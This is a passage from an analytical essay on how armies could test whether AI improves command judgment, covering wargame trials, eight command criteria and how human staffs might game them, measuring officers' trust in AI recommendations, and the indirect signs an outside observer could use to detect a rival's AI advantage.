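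AI could make large trials cheaper. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes GenWar, a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory project that uses language models to write and replay scenarios automatically. Software could also play the enemy, though Kass warns that people often play differently against a computer. The system being tested may change during a long trial, even without an update. Richard and colleagues point out that AI agents with memory carry over what they stored in earlier sessions. Clearing the memory before each game keeps the trial fair, but then the army is testing a different system from the one it would use in war.

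### Eight criteria of effective command

A win rate does not show which part of a headquarters improved. Richard and colleagues judge command by eight criteria, but a staff that knows the criteria could look better on each than it is.

| Criterion | Meaning | How a staff could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Information quality | The picture of the battle is accurate, complete and relevant | Leave doubtful sightings off the map before an accuracy check |
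| Situational awareness | The commander's knowledge is correct and current | Coach the commander on likely test questions |
| Understanding | The commander grasps what the facts imply | Write assessments vague enough to fit any result |
| Shared awareness | Shifts, levels of command and allies have the same picture | Copy one picture everywhere, right or wrong |
| Decision quality | Decisions are appropriate and correct | Write plans in the style the judges like |
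| Decision timeliness | Decisions come in time | Issue a hasty order and correct it later |
| Synchronization | Units coordinate their actions and resources | Plan only simple operations |
| Calibrated trust and oversight | People rely on the system as much as it deserves and can overrule it | Reject a few unimportant recommendations for show |

Among measures of command, only understanding and decision quality come close to measuring judgment, since better radios could improve most of the others. NATO's *Code of Best Practice for C2 Assessment* (2002) holds that no single measure captures how effective command is. It sorts measures into five levels: the physical properties of equipment, the performance of the system, the quality of command, the success of the force, and policy outcomes. Staffs can most easily game measures based on their own work, such as their maps and planning times. Victory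 over an opponent who is also trying to win is much harder to fake, so an army should not conclude that its judgment has improved until its results against such opponents improve too.

Trust is especially hard to measure because, as Richard and colleagues note, officers approve more recommendations both when a system gets better and when approval becomes a habit. They suggest recording which recommendations officers reject and why. Organizers could also plant wrong recommendations at random, much as Kahn and colleagues did with cadets, and count how many bad recommendations officers accept and how many good ones they reject. An officer who rejects recommendations just to look vigilant will do badly on the second count.

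Staffs have reason to manipulate a test if their promotions depend on it, and so does the office that bought the software. Organizers can choose more measures than they need, seal the list before the first wargame, and reveal it only after the last one. Staffs would then find it safer to try to win than to guess which measures count.

### What an outsider can see

An intelligence service that wants to know whether a rival has gained an advantage has to rely on indirect signs, because it cannot run a randomized trial on the rival's staffs. Each sign also has possible explanations other than an advantage.

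| Sign | Innocent explanations | How the rival could hide or fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Better results than its forces predict | Luck, a weak opponent, foreign aid, weapons nobody had counted | Save the system for a major war, or stage exercises with a known winner |
| Faster correction of errors | A new commander, more practice, easier problems | Delay visible changes, or present a long-prepared change as a quick reaction |
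| Different staffs and training | Budget cuts, protection against missile attack, imitation of other armies | Keep the old organization on paper, or open an AI center for show |

To detect better judgment from a rival's results, an observer needs a forecast of how the rival would do without it. Statistical models give only a rough forecast because they leave much of the variation in battle results unexplained. Even if the observer knew that the rival would otherwise win exactly half its battles, detecting a rise to 60 percent would take about 190 battles, nearly a third of the number in Dupuy's database.

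Short winning streaks are common enough to fool people. An army with an even chance in each battle wins at least eight out of ten about 5 percent of the time. An observer who watches 20 such armies has about a two in three chance of seeing at least one do it, and will be tempted to credit something other than luck. The observer can guard against this by choosing the army and writing down the expected results before the fighting starts.

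How quickly an army corrects its errors may be more informative, because one war can supply many examples. An observer could record how many weeks pass between the enemy's first use of a new drone or jammer and the army's response. If the typical delay falls from eight weeks to three across dozens of cases, luck probably isn't the reason. The observer should also check that the responses work, since an army can change its methods quickly without improving them.

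Changes to staffs and training are the easiest signs to see in peacetime, but the weakest evidence of an advantage in judgment. A smaller headquarters may mean that software now does much of the staff's work, or only that the army expects missiles to hit large headquarters. Training is slightly stronger evidence if officers practice overruling the software and working without it, because an army that only wanted to look modern would have less reason to train this way.

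Iraq showed all three signs in 1988 without any AI. It won sudden victories, corrected its mistakes and retrained the Republican Guard. Its planning had improved because of Saddam's reforms, but an observer who did not know about them might have credited a brilliant new adviser, and would probably have misjudged how long the improvement would last.

Several signs together are convincing only if they have separate causes. Suppose an observer starts out 20 percent confident that a rival has gained an advantage from AI, and each sign is twice as likely if the rival has gained one than if it hasn't. Three independent signs multiply the odds by eight, from 1:4 to 2:1, which raises the observer's confidence to 67 percent. If all three follow from one event, such as the arrival of a new commander, they may count as only one sign, which would raise it to 33 percent.

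An observer could also look for an AI's influence in a rival's decisions by describing the rival's situation to widely available models and checking whether its moves have come to resemble their recommendations. Players of the game Diplomacy learned to spot the AI Cicero after meeting it, so repeated contact may help. But the obvious move is often the right one, so a rival could match the models' recommendations without using AI. The comparison could also miss a rival using a model that nobody else has.

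A rival that gains an advantage from an AI system has good reason to hide it, because an enemy who knows about the system can attack it, copy it or feed it false data. The rival can supply a false explanation for its success. In the Second World War, Britain sometimes sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy it had already located by breaking codes, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft. An army with a very good AI forecaster could send out patrols and drones for the same purpose.

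A rival without an advantage in judgment may want to fake one to frighten its neighbors. Announcements, new offices and staged exercises are easy to arrange, so they deserve little weight. Repeated success against an enemy who is fighting back is much harder to fake, but a rival at peace offers no such evidence. Outsiders then see mostly the kinds of evidence that the rival could most easily have arranged.
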